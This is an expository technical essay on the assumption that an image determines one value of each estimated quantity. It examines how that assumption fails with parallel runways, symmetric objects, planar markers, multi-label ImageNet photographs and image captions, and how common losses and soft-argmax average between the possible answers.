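# The assumption that an image determines one value of each semantic variable, and its failure with ambiguous or multiple objects

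## What does it mean for an image to determine one answer?

A camera on a landing aircraft can show the aircraft's lateral offset, which is how far it is to the left or right of the runway's centre line. Systems that estimate such a quantity from an image usually report a point estimate, a single number per image, and their design assumes that the image determines the correct number. That is reasonable when one runway is in view. Suppose, though, that the camera sees two parallel runways whose centre lines are 200 m apart, and the aircraft is lined up with the left one. If positions to the left of a centre line count as negative, its lateral offset is 0 m from the left runway and −200 m from the right runway. Both values are correct, so a request for "the" lateral offset has two possible answers. The numbers painted on the tarmac may distinguish the runways, but they don't indicate which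 runway the request refers to.

Valentin (2022) states the assumption explicitly in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, a master's thesis at ETH Zurich. The thesis, online since 2024, is about how regulators might certify systems built on neural networks. Certifying such systems for every conceivable problem is hopeless, so Valentin first narrows the class of problems with five assumptions. The last is the single-answer assumption, which uses terms from the others.

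### Content and style

In the thesis's use case, a system with a single camera has to estimate two quantities for an aircraft on a runway: the lateral offset, within ±10 m, and the yaw, which is the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's direction, within ±15°. Outside those ranges the system isn't expected to estimate correctly, but it should detect that it has left them and reject the image. Light, location and stray objects may vary much more freely.

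Valentin treats the image as the product of a process that starts from a short list of facts about the scene, the semantic variables. Content variables are the ones that the system must estimate, here offset and yaw. Style variables are all the others that shape the image, such as the time of day, including some that nobody has thought to list. With $v^c$ for content, $v^s$ for style and $x$ for the image, the process is

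$$x = g^*(v), \qquad v = (v^c, v^s).$$

The function $g^*$ stands for everything that turns a scene into pixels. Nobody knows it in full, and it is partly random, so the same description fits many images that differ in the texture of the grass, the exact position of the sun or the noise in the sensor. Which properties count as content and which as style depends on the task. For photographs of faces, the viewing angle may be content and the person's features style in one task, and the reverse may hold in another.

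An estimator has to infer $v^c$ from $x$, which is a problem when one image is consistent with several values of $v^c$. It is not a problem when one description can produce many images, since a network can learn that a shadow across the tarmac leaves the offset unchanged.

Valentin treats the choice of runway as style, which the system is supposed to ignore. This is right as long as each picture contains one runway, because three metres left of the centre line means the same thing at any airport. When a picture contains two runways, the offset has no value until somebody specifies which runway to measure it from, so the choice of runway becomes part of the question.

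### The unimodality assumption

The first of the five assumptions is that these semantic variables and the process $g^*$ exist. The second and third are that content variables are numbers and are independent of one another and of style, so the time of day gives no information about the yaw. The fourth is that the designers know each content variable's range and distribution in advance and have training images from the whole range.

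The fifth assumption, unimodality, is that for any image $x$ there is only one $v^c$ that may go with it, "up to some error margin or uncertainty". Formally, the distribution $p(v^c \mid x)$ has "one clearly distinct mode", or peak. (The thesis prints $c^c$ for $v^c$ here, evidently a slip.) Valentin gives a counterexample: in an image with two adjacent runways, it is unclear which of them $v$ should describe. In a footnote, he calls the assumption "mostly a practical one", because many machine-learning methods have difficulty predicting a distribution with several peaks, and adds that an appropriate model allows one to relax it. He therefore justifies the assumption by the limits of common methods and does not claim that images actually satisfy it.

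The informal and formal wordings differ slightly. Suppose an image leaves a probability of 0.9 on one runway and 0.1 on the other. Two values are still possible, which violates the informal version. But one peak is nine times as tall as the other, and since the definition sets no threshold, a lenient reader might call it clearly distinct. In a landing system, a one-in-ten chance of a 200 m error is far too large to ignore, so the stricter reading is the useful one.

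The assumption also applies to each content variable separately, so an image can satisfy it for one variable and break it for another. If an image shows two parallel runways, the aircraft's yaw is the same relative to both, but its offset from each is different.

The stated range of ±10 m identifies the correct offset only if the aircraft is near the runway on which it is supposed to land. Two centre lines 200 m apart cannot both lie within 10 m of one aircraft, so a system that relies on the range can discard −200 m. But if the crew has lined up with the wrong runway, −200 m is the true offset, and the system has discarded the correct answer. Relying on the range therefore assumes part of what the camera was meant to determine. An aircraft still on approach needs a wider range in any case, and ±300 m includes both candidates.

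Other parts of machine learning use a stronger version of this assumption. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies when an algorithm can recover content and style from separate collections of images, such as handwritten digits in different colours. Its model has an invertible generating function, so each image determines both its content and its style exactly. Valentin requires only the content to be recoverable, and only approximately. Invertibility helps Timilsina and colleagues prove theorems, and they describe the model as widely adopted in their field. But if content means the identity of "the" digit, the model does not cover an image with two digits side by side.

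### Prior, posterior and peaks

The distribution $p(v^c \mid x)$ is the posterior: it gives the probability of each value of the content variable after one has taken the image into account. The prior, $p(v^c)$, gives the probabilities beforehand. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$p(v^c \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid v^c)\, p(v^c)}{p(x)}.$$

The term $p(x \mid v^c)$ measures how likely the image is given a candidate value, and $p(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

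The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two candidates. A robot is in room A or room B, and its initial guess gives room A a probability of 3/4. It takes one picture, which has a probability of 3/4 in room A and 1/2 in room B. The overall probability of the picture is then 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 11/16, and the posterior probability of room A is 9/16 divided by 11/16, or 9/11. The picture raises the probability of room A from 0.75 to about 0.82, so "room A" is a decent guess but will be wrong in two cases out of eleven.

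For the parallel runways, let L be the hypothesis that the request concerns the left runway and R the hypothesis that it concerns the right one. The camera would have taken the same picture either way, so $p(x \mid L) = p(x \mid R)$. The two terms cancel, and the posterior equals the prior, however sharp and detailed the image is in other respects. Even odds stay even, and a prior of 0.9 for the left runway, based on a flight plan, stays at 0.9.

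Because the offset is a continuous quantity, its posterior is a curve. Suppose that the system, once it knows which runway to use, measures the offset with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 3 m. With even odds, the posterior is

$$p(v^c \mid x) = 0.5\,\mathcal{N}(0,\, 3^2) + 0.5\,\mathcal{N}(-200,\, 3^2),$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ denotes a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, with its centre and squared standard deviation in brackets. This posterior is multimodal: it has more than one peak. (The same word often describes systems that combine several kinds of data, such as images and text, which is a separate matter.)

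Roboticists dealt with probability distributions with several peaks long before neural networks became standard in image processing. *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 2011), which covers museum tour-guide robots of the late 1990s, describes a robot that has a map of its surroundings but does not know where on the map it is. When its sensors detect a door, the probability rises next to every door on the map, so the distribution over the robot's position has several peaks. The paper calls a single peak around the true position the usual case. The Kalman filter, a standard method for updating a position estimate as measurements arrive, assumes this case because it represents the position by one Gaussian. Fox and colleagues point out that it cannot represent a robot that may be at any of several distinct places.

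### Imprecision and ambiguity

A single runway in fog gives a different kind of uncertainty, imprecision. The edges blur and many neighbouring offsets fit the image about equally well, so the posterior has one wide peak. The unimodality assumption permits this through the "error margin" in its wording. It excludes ambiguity, where the posterior has two narrow peaks with nothing between them.

The usual summary figures do not separate the two. Compare the two-peaked posterior above with a single wide Gaussian that has its centre at −100 m and a standard deviation of 100 m:

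| | One wide peak | Two narrow peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −100 m | −100 m |
| Standard deviation | 100 m | 100 m |
| Probability that the offset is within 10 m of −100 m | 8% | practically 0 |
| Probability that the offset is within 10 m of 0 m or of −200 m | 10% | 99.9% |

Someone given only the mean and the standard deviation could not tell whether they came from the wide peak or the narrow peaks. Given the image, −100 m is the most probable value with the wide peak but almost impossible with the narrow ones.

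The remedies also differ. A better lens or a clearer day narrows a wide peak. With two runways, the same improvement might narrow each peak from 3 m to 1 m, but both would remain. Better measurements can even create the ambiguity. The sum of two equally weighted Gaussians with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, so for runways 200 m apart the peaks merge when the standard deviation is 100 m or more. Far out and in haze, the posterior may therefore have a single broad peak, which satisfies the assumption, and then split into two peaks as the aircraft approaches and the measurements improve.

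### From pixels to a position

Landing systems usually estimate the aircraft's full pose, which consists of three position coordinates and three orientation angles. Lateral offset and yaw are two of these six numbers. In a common method, a neural network first locates keypoints, the places in the image where known physical points appear, and a procedure called Perspective-n-Point (PnP) then computes the pose from them. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) lists several recent systems of this type, in which a fast object detector from the YOLO family finds the runway. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026), the keypoints are the four corners of the runway.

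PnP works because the real-world coordinates of those corners are on record. Given a trial pose, the geometry of the camera dictates the pixel at which each corner should appear. The solver adjusts the pose until these predicted pixels lie as close as possible to the ones that the network found. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, write this as

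$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{k} \left\| \hat{y}_k - \mathrm{proj}(\xi_k \mid \beta) \right\|^2_{\Sigma_k^{-1}}.$$

Here $\hat{y}_k$ is the detected pixel position of corner $k$, $\xi_k$ is its real position, $\mathrm{proj}$ is the camera projection, and $\beta$ is the pose. The subscript $\Sigma_k^{-1}$ means that corners with a larger estimated uncertainty count for less. The residual is the mismatch that remains at the best pose. Four corners supply eight pixel coordinates for six unknowns, and the two extra coordinates make it possible to check whether the corners are consistent with one another. Three corners supply only six coordinates, which leaves none for this check. This matters because, as *Keyline Detection with YOLO* notes, corners can drop out of view during the final approach.

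The calculation outputs one pose, and Bruvik and colleagues model its uncertainty with one Gaussian, so the method assumes a unimodal distribution. The coordinates $\xi_k$ belong to a runway chosen beforehand, and the sum has no term for the possibility that the four detected corners belong to an adjacent runway.

An earlier step makes that choice. In the landing pipeline of *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026), each detection comes with a confidence score, and only the selected keypoints reach the PnP solver. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) simulated the detector by cropping every image to a 224 × 224 pixel window that contained the runway. Their network then predicted one Gaussian for each corner, with a typical standard deviation of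 about one pixel. That standard deviation describes how well the network can place the corners of the runway it is given, and doesn't include the probability that the earlier step picked the wrong runway.

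## When does an image support more than one answer?

When an image shows two parallel runways, two offsets are correct because the question does not specify a runway. An image can also support several answers because an object looks the same from different sides, the camera has lost the depth information needed to choose between the answers, or people disagree about the right label. These causes overlap in practice but need different remedies, and a sharper camera helps with only some of them.

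An image may support several answers when an observer who knew everything about the scene, including the parts the camera cannot see, would give only one. In that case, the image lacks information and the uncertainty is about the world. If the observer would still have several correct answers, the question is defective.

### Several objects fit the question

An observer who knows everything about the two runways still cannot say what "the" lateral offset is, so more pixels or a second camera would not help. Naming the runway in the question would help, because "what is the offset from runway 27 left?" has one answer. The missing name is not in the image, but the landing clearance normally includes it.

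The system then has to find runway 27 left in the image. If the painted numbers are too blurred to read, it may still have two candidates, but only one is now correct, and a better lens could show which. Specifying the runway removes the ambiguity in the question. The remaining uncertainty is about the world, and measurements can reduce it.

Suppose an image from a car's camera shows a red traffic signal for turning left and a green one for going straight. The question "Is the light green?" also has two correct answers here. Asking whether the light is green for a car in this lane that is going straight leaves only one, although the system may need a map that assigns signals to lanes to find it.

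### Symmetry and repetition

A plain round cup without a handle looks the same at every rotation about its vertical axis. The posterior for the angle is therefore flat, which violates the unimodality assumption just as two peaks would. For a square box with identical sides, the posterior has four peaks, 90° apart. If the cup has a handle hidden behind it, a range of angles remains possible, and a picture from the other side would reveal the angle. More pictures can't help with the cup that has no handle, but a robot doesn't need the angle to pick it up, so the sensible remedy is to stop estimating it.

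Repeating structures cause a similar problem. Suppose a surgeon needs to find the third lumbar vertebra on an X-ray. The lower back normally has five lumbar vertebrae, which look much alike, and the surgeon can identify them by counting up from the sacrum, the bone at the base of the spine. A close-up that cuts off the sacrum may fit several positions along the spine, each one vertebra apart. Only one position is correct, and mistakes about it have led surgeons to operate at the wrong level. A wider image would show which position is correct, but a sharper image of the same bones would help only if it showed a distinctive feature that the surgeon could match with an earlier scan.

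Even an image of a single runway can be ambiguous, because the runway's rectangular outline is symmetric. The four corners form the same pattern from either end, so unless they are labeled, they fit two poses, one on approach from each direction. The number painted at the near end or a compass reading would distinguish the two.

### Information lost in projection

A camera records the direction from which light arrives but not how far the light has travelled, so different scenes can produce the same image. Vaswani (2008), in *Particle Filtering for Large Dimensional State Spaces with Multimodal Observation Likelihoods*, gives a similar numerical example of a sensor that measures the square of a quantity, plus noise. If the reading is 9, the quantity is near 3 or near −3. A more precise sensor would narrow the likelihood peaks around these two values but would not rule out either one.

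A single image can also fit more than one human pose. If a 25 cm forearm has a projected length corresponding to 20 cm from a distant camera, then by Pythagoras' theorem one end must be 15 cm nearer to the camera than the other, but the image barely indicates which end. The upper arms, forearms, thighs and shins make eight such segments, and two options for each give 256 combinations. Anatomy excludes many of them, since elbows and knees do not bend backwards. If an arm is hidden behind the body, a continuous range of positions remains. Snelgar, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Geometric Guidance for Probabilistic Human Pose Estimation with Diffusion Models*, conclude that several poses, possibly infinitely many, are plausible for one image, and note that many earlier methods assume a single one. The person has only one pose, so this is uncertainty about the world, and a second camera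 to the side would remove much of it.

Engineers have studied the effect most closely for flat markers such as the AprilTag, a printed square of known size that robots use to work out where they are. A marker looks almost the same whether its left or its right edge is tilted towards the camera by a given angle. Lardinoit, Lee and colleagues (2026) call the two views of an AprilTag "virtually identical" in *SteinPnP*, which presents a pose solver that can return several answers.

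The two mirrored poses produce nearly identical images. If a marker 10 cm wide is 1 m from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, tilting it by 15° shrinks its width in the image by about 3%, whichever way it tilts. Only perspective distinguishes the two directions. The nearer edge is about 101.3 pixels long and the farther one 98.7, and in the mirrored pose these lengths swap, so the direction of the tilt has to be inferred from a difference of 2.6 pixels. This difference falls with the square of the distance, so at 3 m it is only 0.3 pixels, which a small error in locating the corners can hide.

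In theory, the image of a flat marker determines its pose. *Mapping and Localization from Planar Markers* (2016) explains that when the corners are measured perfectly, the pose with the smaller residual is always correct. With realistic noise it may not be, and when the two residuals are similar, choosing either pose is unsafe. A solver can also return the mirrored pose when it fits worse than the correct one. *Robust pose estimation from a planar target* shows that the error has two separate minima even with wide-angle lenses and nearby targets, so a solver that improves its estimate in small steps may settle in the wrong one.

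According to *BlobBoards* (2026), which proposes a new type of marker, perspective separates the two poses well when the marker is large in the image and strongly foreshortened, and poorly when it is small or faces the camera almost squarely. The marker's pattern does not help the BlobBoards detector choose between the poses, because the same matched points fit both. *STag* (2017) also lists very oblique views among the difficult cases, perhaps because they make the marker small in the image. It reports that in difficult views the estimate jumped at random between the two poses.

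These jumps change the marker's estimated orientation but leave its estimated position relative to the camera almost unchanged. They still matter to a drone that needs its own position relative to the marker, which depends on that orientation. In the example above, the two poses place the camera 26 cm from the marker's central axis on opposite sides, a difference of 52 cm at a distance of 1 m.

*Resolving Marker Pose Ambiguity by Robust Rotation Averaging with Clique Constraints* (2019) classes about 25% of pose solutions for flat markers as ambiguous. This figure depends on the paper's cut-off for a ratio that indicates ambiguity, and it would also change with the distance, tilt and lens, so it is not a general rate for flat markers.

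More pixels, a closer view, a view from another angle or a marker that is not flat can each make it possible to tell the poses apart. The *quARtet Marker* (2026) combines four tilted tags in one printed object and computes a single pose from all their corners. If only one tag remains visible, some of the ambiguity can return.

A runway is also flat, but its mirrored pose would place the aircraft upside down beyond the far end, so the attitude instruments can exclude that pose. Losing a corner is more serious because up to four different poses can fit the remaining three points with zero residual.

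Outside knowledge of this sort acts through the prior. If the quantity in the squared-sensor example was 3 a moment ago and changes slowly, −3 becomes very unlikely. Vaswani gives an example with two temperature sensors, one of which has failed. The posterior has one peak when the temperature typically changes little between readings (a variance of 1) and two when it changes more (a variance of 5). In another example, the only sensor fails, the taller peak is the wrong one, and the correct peak is so small that a numerical method might miss it.

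### Contestable labels

People can disagree about what to call an object even when it is in plain view. One photograph in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was labelled "Saharan horned viper". In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) changed the label to "sidewinder", an American snake that looks nearly identical to a non-expert. They confirmed the species by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The snake belongs to one species, so the uncertainty was about a fact of the world, and information from outside the image resolved it.

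No such research could settle whether a toy gun counts as a gun, or whether a woollen cardigan belongs under "cardigan" or "wool". An observer who knew everything about the cardigan would accept both labels. Such questions need a definition or permission to give more than one answer.

Both problems often occur together in medical images. Suppose two doctors outline the same tumour on a scan, and one draws a circle 20 mm across while the other draws one 24 mm across. The second outline encloses 44% more area. The doctors may disagree partly about how far the tumour extends, which a better scan or a tissue sample could help to establish, and partly about whether to include the swelling around it, which only a written rule can decide. The rate of disagreement between annotators therefore depends on their instructions as well as the quality of the scans, and the rate for one organ or type of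 scan is a poor guide to the rate for another.

### How many images have several valid labels?

The best counts come from ImageNet, which contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, each with one label. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020), ImageNet's creators searched the web for the name of a class, then asked crowd workers whether each photograph contained an object of that class and told them to ignore everything else. The label is therefore the class name used in the search that found the photograph, and the workers never had to compare it with other possible labels.

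Tsipras and colleagues examined 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class. Annotators chose a label for each distinct object from a shortlist of plausible ones and identified the main object. They found objects from more than one class in 2,156 photographs. In 650 of these, most annotators picked a main object that differed from the ImageNet label, so some original labels would be wrong even if the question were "what is the main object?" Annotators accepted far fewer labels when they saw the options side by side than when they judged each label separately. When they judged labels separately, they chose some other label at least as often as the original for nearly 40% of the photographs.

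In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) checked the labels of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing. They kept the original label where six models agreed with it, and had five raters review each of the other 24,889 photographs. About 29% of these photographs had several objects or fell under duplicate classes such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

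The study also shows that a model's high accuracy does not mean that each image has only one correct label. Photographs of desktop computers usually show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the valid labels would match the label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time. Two leading models matched it 71% of the time, evidently because they had learned which valid label the labelling procedure tended to produce.

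Two more recent studies come from a group in Prague. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 625 classes, leaving out most of the animals that only experts can tell apart. Volkov and colleagues then relabelled the whole validation set with seven trained annotators, who could consult several models' suggestions.

| Study | Photographs examined | What annotators had to label | Share with several valid labels |
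|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 24,889 of 50,000 | Each proposed label, if 95% sure | 29% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | Each distinct object, from a shortlist | 21.6% |
| Kisel and colleagues | 31,250 | All objects from ImageNet classes | 37.9% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | Objects that stand out at first sight | 33.3% |

These shares are not directly comparable. The 29% applies only to the photographs that Beyer and colleagues re-rated, and amounts to about 7,200 photographs, or 14% of the full set. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher rate to their original instruction to label every visible object. They abandoned that instruction because some objects were only a few dozen pixels across, and the number of labels came to depend on how hard each annotator looked. The share of photographs with several labels depends partly on which objects one agrees to count,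 so it has no single true value.

How often an image has several valid labels also depends on the choice of photographs. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) finds several valid labels for about 16% of photographs in the original ImageNet validation set and 48% in ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the same classes. But the labels for the two sets come from different procedures. The paper cites an earlier count of 1,000 sampled photographs that gave a much smaller gap, with 30.0% for the original set and 34.4% for ImageNetV2.

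An image with several correct labels is also different from one with a wrong label. Volkov and colleagues judge about 12% of the original labels incorrect, including those of the 3.8% of photographs that show no object from any ImageNet class. They conclude that the single-label task is well defined for only some of the photographs. Their main remedy is to draw a box around each object to specify which object the label should describe, though a boxed cardigan could still be labeled either "cardigan" or "wool".

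None of these rates applies to landing systems. No one appears to have published a count of how often a landing camera has two candidate runways in view, and the share of flights that use airports with several runways is only a rough substitute. Comparable figures also seem to be missing for driving scenes with several relevant traffic lights and for X-rays that cut off the landmark needed to count vertebrae.

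### Matching images with text

A photograph has even more valid captions than valid labels. Chun and Russakovsky (2026), in *Multiplicity is an Inevitable and Inherent Challenge in Multimodal Learning*, argue that the relation between images and text is inherently many-to-many. Models are usually trained as if each photograph had one correct caption and each caption had one correct photograph. Chun and Russakovsky call the existence of other valid matches multiplicity, and argue that it is not noise or labelling error.

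They give three reasons. First, many different photographs can show a grey cat in a Santa hat, and many sentences can describe each of them. Second, a photograph records far more detail than a caption, so the caption's writer has to choose what to include. Third, the correct match depends on the task, because a caption might cover the main object, the background or what is likely to happen next. These are mostly defects in the question, because even the all-knowing observer would find more than one correct sentence about the cat.

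Their main evidence is an earlier study of COCO Caption, a widely used set of photographs with captions. The data set lists one matching photograph for each caption and five matching captions for each photograph. The study found an average of 8.5 matching photographs per caption and 17.9 matching captions per photograph. Five models proposed up to 25 candidates for each caption or photograph, and people then checked them, so the averages may leave out matches that none of the models proposed.

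The missing matches affect training. Suppose a batch contains four photographs of nearly the same scene, each with its own caption, and every caption fits every photograph. There are 16 valid pairs, but the data set records only four. Contrastive learning, a common training method, pulls recorded pairs together and pushes all others apart, so it penalises the model for 12 correct matches.

Chun and Russakovsky discuss two objections. The first is that larger models and data sets will keep improving results without any change of method. They accept that average scores may rise for a while, but reply that the scores become less reliable when the tests count valid answers as errors. The second is that careful design, such as longer captions or a narrower task, can avoid the problem. They grant that this reduces multiplicity but say it sacrifices generality, and that a long caption is still only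 one of many that would fit.

Their reply to the design objection is convincing for general-purpose systems but weaker for narrow ones. A landing system doesn't need to accept an ambiguous phrase like "the runway", so its designers can require every request to name a specific runway. That makes the question unambiguous, but it doesn't recover depth that the camera never recorded or make the painted numbers easier to read.

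## What does a single-answer model report when there are two?

A network with a single output still gives a number when an image has two correct answers. Which number it gives depends mostly on the loss, the formula that scores its errors during training. Suppose the aircraft is now lined up with the right-hand runway, so its lateral offset is 0 m from that runway and +200 m from the left one. If the request is equally likely to concern either runway, and the system measures each offset with a standard deviation of 2 m, the posterior is

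$$p(v^c \mid x) = 0.5\,\mathcal{N}(0,\, 2^2) + 0.5\,\mathcal{N}(200,\, 2^2).$$

A training set with this posterior contains many nearly identical pictures, half labelled near 0 m and half near 200 m. Nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two halves, so the network has to give the same output $a$ for all of them. Training moves $a$ towards the value with the lowest average loss, and the derivations below assume that it reaches that value.

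### Squared error

The most common loss for estimating a number is the squared error, $(a - v^c)^2$. Its average over the posterior splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(a - v^c)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(v^c) + \left(a - \mathbb{E}[v^c]\right)^2.$$

Only the second part depends on $a$, and it is zero when $a$ equals the posterior mean. Because of this effect, called mode averaging, the network learns to output 100 m, a value that is almost impossible given the image.

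The remaining loss is the variance, 2² + 100² = 10,004 m². *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) likewise splits the minimum loss into the variance within each mode (here 4 m²) and the variance between modes (here 10,000 m²).

Training on squared error favors the midpoint, which is never right, over an answer that is right half the time, because squaring makes one error of 200 m count as much as four errors of 100 m. A network that always reported 0 m would be almost exactly right for half the pictures and wrong by 200 m for the rest, which gives a root-mean-square error of 141 m. A network that always reported the midpoint would be wrong by about 100 m every time, which gives a root-mean-square error of 100 m.

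When one value is more likely than the other, the mean moves toward it but still falls between the two peaks. If the offset of 0 m has a probability of 0.9, the mean is 20 m, which is ten standard deviations from the nearer peak.

An autopilot could make this worse. Suppose it steers to bring the reported offset to zero, and the network has learned to average the two offsets at every position. The autopilot responds to the first report of +100 m by steering left. Halfway between the runways, the aircraft's offsets are +100 m from the left one and −100 m from the right one, so the network reports their mean, 0 m, which would place the aircraft on the centre line. The autopilot then holds the aircraft over the grass between the runways.

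### Absolute error

The average absolute error, $|a - v^c|$, is lowest when $a$ is the median. A small increase in $a$ raises the error for every label below it and lowers the error for every label above it by the same amount, so the two effects balance when half the probability lies on each side. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), a theoretical study of how to score single-number forecasts, gives the general rule that the mean minimizes expected squared error and the median minimizes expected absolute error.

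When the two candidates are equally likely, the median is 100 m by symmetry, but other outputs between them have almost the same loss. An output anywhere in the gap is $a$ metres from one candidate and $200 - a$ from the other, so its average error is always 100 m. Directly on a peak, the average error is only 100.8 m. Where training ends up may therefore depend on the network's starting point and on chance variation in the data.

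Even a slight imbalance in the labels determines which runway the median falls near. If 51% of the labels refer to the runway at 0 m, the median is about 4 m, and if 90% do, it is 0.3 m. A model trained with absolute error therefore tends to report a plausible offset from the runway that is more common in the training data, and its output does not indicate that there is another runway.

Many vision systems use the Huber loss, which is squared for small errors and absolute for large ones. According to *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021), the best prediction under this loss is a distinct quantity, with the median and the mean as limiting cases. If the loss switches from squared to absolute at 10 m, the gradients from the two runways cancel across most of the gap between them, as they do with absolute error. If it switches well above 200 m, the network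 reports the mean.

### A Gaussian with its own standard deviation

Some networks output a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, so that they can indicate how uncertain each estimate is. The usual loss is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which is low when the predicted bell curve gives the true value a high density. Without its constant term, it is

$$\ell = \log \sigma + \frac{(v^c - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

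Averaging over the posterior replaces the squared term with the expression from the squared-error case:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] = \log \sigma + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v^c) + \left(\mu - \mathbb{E}[v^c]\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The best $\mu$ is again the posterior mean, whatever $\sigma$ is. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma$ to zero then gives $\sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}(v^c)$. The fitted Gaussian therefore has the mean of the whole mixture, 100 m, and its standard deviation, 100.02 m. Almost all of that standard deviation comes from the distance between the runways.

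| Offset | True density per metre | Fitted density per metre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.10 | 0.0024 |
| 100 m | below 10⁻⁵⁴⁰ | 0.0040 |
| 200 m | 0.10 | 0.0024 |

The fitted density is highest at 100 m, where the true density is practically zero, and is about 40 times too low at the two correct offsets.

The loss is also much higher for a narrow Gaussian centered on one runway. With $\mu$ = 0 m and $\sigma$ = 2 m, half the labels would be 100 standard deviations from the mean, and the average loss would be about 2,500, compared with 5.1 for the wide Gaussian.

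Valentin and colleagues train their runway-corner network with this loss, applied to pixel coordinates. Their printed formula has $\log|\Sigma|$ where the Gaussian formula has $\frac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma|$. Training with the printed formula would make the reported standard deviations too small by a factor of √2, so they would have to be raised by about 41% to match the errors. Valentin and colleagues find that an increase of about 20% is enough, so the printed formula probably contains a misprint.

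### Averaging in trained networks

*Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (Baattrup, Jeppe and colleagues, 2026) tested these predictions on a problem like the squared sensor described earlier. The unknown quantity is equally likely to be anywhere between −5 and 5, and the input is its square plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each input well above zero therefore has two equally likely answers, one positive and one negative.

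After training on 50,000 examples with squared error, the network reported approximately 0 for every input. Its root-mean-square error was 2.88, about what always answering 0 would give, since the quantity's standard deviation is 2.89. This was still the lowest error of any method in the comparison. Single random draws from a model that represented both peaks had an error of 4.06, about √2 times as large, which is the same ratio as 141 m to 100 m in the runway example. When Baattrup and colleagues averaged many draws from such a model, the error fell to 2.88.

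The network with a Gaussian output produced one wide bump near 0 wherever the true posterior had two separate peaks. Baattrup and colleagues also compared the methods using a score for the whole predicted distribution (lower is better), which equals the absolute error when the prediction is a single number. The squared-error network scored 2.49, the Gaussian network 1.51 and a model with two Gaussians 1.29.

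In a second experiment, the task was to reconstruct an angle between particles from simulated collisions in which two particles escape the detector. A network trained with squared error had a root-mean-square error of 1.51, against 1.74 for an algebraic solver that picks one of the possible solutions. A model that could represent several peaks did much better than either on the score for whole distributions, scoring 0.55 against their 0.94 and 1.04. Neither experiment used camera images, but the derivations depend only on the posterior, so the same should hold for images whose posterior has the same shape.

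*Resolving Multi-Modal Regression by Difference-Quotient-Based Clustering* (2026) measures error as the distance to the nearest correct output, which penalises mode averaging. The midpoint between the runways then has an error of 100 m, while either runway has an error near zero. However, an aircraft lined up with the wrong runway would also count as correct.

### Soft-argmax

A system that computes the pose from keypoints can average earlier, while locating the corners in the image. Valentin and colleagues locate the corners with an output layer called soft-argmax. Their network first reduces the 224 × 224 pixel crop to a coarse grid of features, normally 7 × 7 cells in ResNet18, one of the networks they tested. A small additional layer then gives every cell one score per runway corner, producing a heatmap $h$ for each corner.

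The next operation, softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The estimated horizontal position is the average of the cell positions with these weights:

$$P_{i,j} = \frac{e^{h[i,j]}}{\sum_{i',j'} e^{h[i',j']}}, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{i,j} P_{i,j}\,\frac{j}{W'-1}.$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the row and column of a cell, and $W'$ is the number of columns. A result of 0 means the left edge of the grid, and 1 means the right edge. The vertical position is calculated the same way. Another layer predicts the standard deviation from features pooled over the whole grid, rather than calculating it from the spread of the heatmap.

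Averaging makes the method precise. Neighbouring cells in a 7 × 7 grid are about 37 pixels apart, but when a corner lies between two cells, the network can give weight to both, and the average falls between them. With ResNet18, soft-argmax had a mean error of 0.80 pixels, compared with 1.46 for a conventional output layer. With EfficientNet B5, the errors were 0.50 and 10.59 pixels.

The justification for soft-argmax assumes a single peak. *2D/3D Pose Estimation and Action Recognition using Multitask Deep Learning* (2018) argues that the average it computes is close to the highest point if the distribution is pointed enough. *End-to-End Learning of Geometry and Context for Deep Stereo Regression* (2017), which uses the same operation to estimate depth from two cameras, shows that it is accurate for a curve with one peak and notes that all values influence the output. *A Survey on Deep Learning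 Techniques for Stereo-based Depth Estimation* (2020) warns that with other distributions the result may be far from every peak.

One row of seven cells is enough to show this. Suppose the network gives a score of 5 to cells 1 and 5, which contain the same corner of two different runways, and 0 to the others:

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
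| Weight | 0.003 | 0.492 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.492 | 0.003 |

The weighted average is 0.492 × (1 + 5) + 0.003 × (0 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6), or 3.0 with unrounded weights. Dividing by 6 gives $\hat{x}$ = 0.5, the middle of the crop. Soft-argmax has placed the corner in cell 3, which has a weight of 0.3% in the heatmap.

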